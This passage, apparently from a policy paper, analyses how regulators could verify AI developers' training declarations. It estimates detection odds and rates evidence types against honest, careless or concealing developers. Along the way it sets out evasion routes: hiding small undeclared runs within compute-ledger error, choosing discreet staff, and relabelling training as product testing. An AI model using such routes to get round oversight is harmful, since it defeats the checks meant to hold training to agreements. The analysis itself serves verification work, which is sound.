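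In declared runs, a violation that passes one check may fail another. A false reward in the logs may pass a check of the weight updates but fail when a verifier reruns the tests. A grader that secretly receives test results may pass every rerun, but an engineer who reads its inputs may notice them. If three checks each independently miss half of these violations, together they miss one in eight.

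For small undeclared runs, the gaps overlap badly. Recomputation and attestation cover only the runs and chips that the verifier knows about. A small run fits within the error of a compute ledger, tests of the finished model are weak, and few people need to know. Suppose the ledger has a 5% chance of exposing the run and five people know about it, each with a 5% chance of reporting it. The combined chance of detection is

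1 − 0.95 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 26%

and the other kinds of evidence add almost nothing. Even 26% may be too high, because a developer that hides a run will probably choose staff who are unlikely to talk.

Better checks on declared runs would not raise this figure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the general point that a cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the system is only as strong as that route. If verifiers caught 95% of violations in declared runs and 26% in undeclared ones, a developer trying to avoid detection would use an undeclared run and have a 26% chance of being caught.

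With distillation, how much the checks overlap depends on who trained the teacher. The student passes most checks because its logs are accurate, its updates can be reproduced and it uses very little compute. But if the same developer trained the teacher on a known cluster, that run used its own compute and staff and should have its own declaration, which a verifier could connect to the student's through the lineage field. If the teacher belongs to a company outside the regulator's reach, the verifier has few sources of evidence other than that company's access logs, purchase records and the developer's staff.

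The third premise is true when different parties hold the evidence. To misstate the rewards in run 2, the developer would need false logs that match its checkpoints, its cloud company's bills and any signatures from the hardware. Each forgery may also involve more people who could report it. The premise is weaker if the developer holds all the records and automates the work. It doesn't apply to a run that the developer leaves out, because an omission needs no forged logs.

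Deterrence therefore also depends on the size of the penalty. A violation is unprofitable only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. At a 95% chance of detection, a fine slightly larger than the gain is enough, but at 26% it must be almost four times the gain, which may be more than the law allows for a commercially valuable model. The argument for combining evidence holds for declared runs, and for distillation when the teacher model is within reach. For small undeclared runs, combining evidence helps modestly at best, and mostly through people who know about the runs.

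### Evidence and the three kinds of developer

The value of each kind of evidence also depends on whether the developer is mistaken, cutting corners or concealing a breach.

| Evidence | Mistaken | Corner-cutting | Concealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Strong: open logs reveal the error | Useful: logs kept for other purposes may contradict the declaration | Weak alone: the developer controls them |
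| Recomputation | Limited: an accurate log of a faulty run still matches | Strong: careless misstatements fail to reproduce | Useful, but only for declared runs |
| Hardware attestation | Useful: confirms which grader version ran | Useful: staff can't tidy signed records later | Partial: covers only attested chips |
| Compute accounts | Limited: may reveal a forgotten run | Useful: a large omission leaves a gap | Weak for small runs, which fit within the error |
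| Traces in the model | Weak: a habit can have several causes | Weak: gives a lead, not proof | Weak: the developer can withhold the earlier checkpoint |
| Lineage records | Strong: reveal teachers a team overlooked | Useful: purchases and filters may show an omitted teacher | Weak if the teacher's owner keeps its logs private |
| Insiders and auditors | Strong: staff can explain odd entries | Strong: many people know and few have agreed to lie | Uncertain: the group may be small and loyal |

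A regulator with a limited budget should probably start with records, lineage and staff interviews. These need little new technology and work well against mistakes and corner-cutting, the only failures developers have publicly admitted so far. Attestation and better accounting of compute matter more if the regulator expects developers to conceal what they did.

### Form-filling and relabelled work

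One objection to detailed reporting is that it rewards companies that are good at paperwork. A developer might fill in all seven fields with approved phrases while its engineers carry on as before. The sample answer in the EU's documentation form, which describes training in a few sentences, suggests how easily this could happen. The developer might also move its most valuable training into a category the form omits.

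The best protection against empty answers is to ask for fewer descriptions and more data. The training software can produce the episode lengths, credit rule and compute automatically, and an auditor can compare a random sample with the logs. Good lawyers can't make a list of episode lengths vague. For the remaining fields, an auditor could pick one grader and ask the engineer who built it to explain the entry. If the engineer has never seen the declaration, that suggests the company treated it as a formality.

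Relabelling is harder to prevent. A developer could describe long rollouts as product testing and later train on the successful ones. The broad definition covers this, and the verifier could check the compute ledger for categories that grow suddenly after the rule takes effect. But a few hours of relabelled work would be as hard to detect as a small undeclared run.

Some of the shift would be legal, because developers who cannot reward long episodes by outcome may get similar abilities by giving an agent more computation while it works, which a declaration about training would not cover. Osogami's limit on autonomous actions would cover this. In its simplest form, it lets agents take T actions in a row only once experience has shown that sequences of up to T − 1 are very safe. The limit would also restrict every useful long task, including those done by agents whose developers trained them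 as promised.
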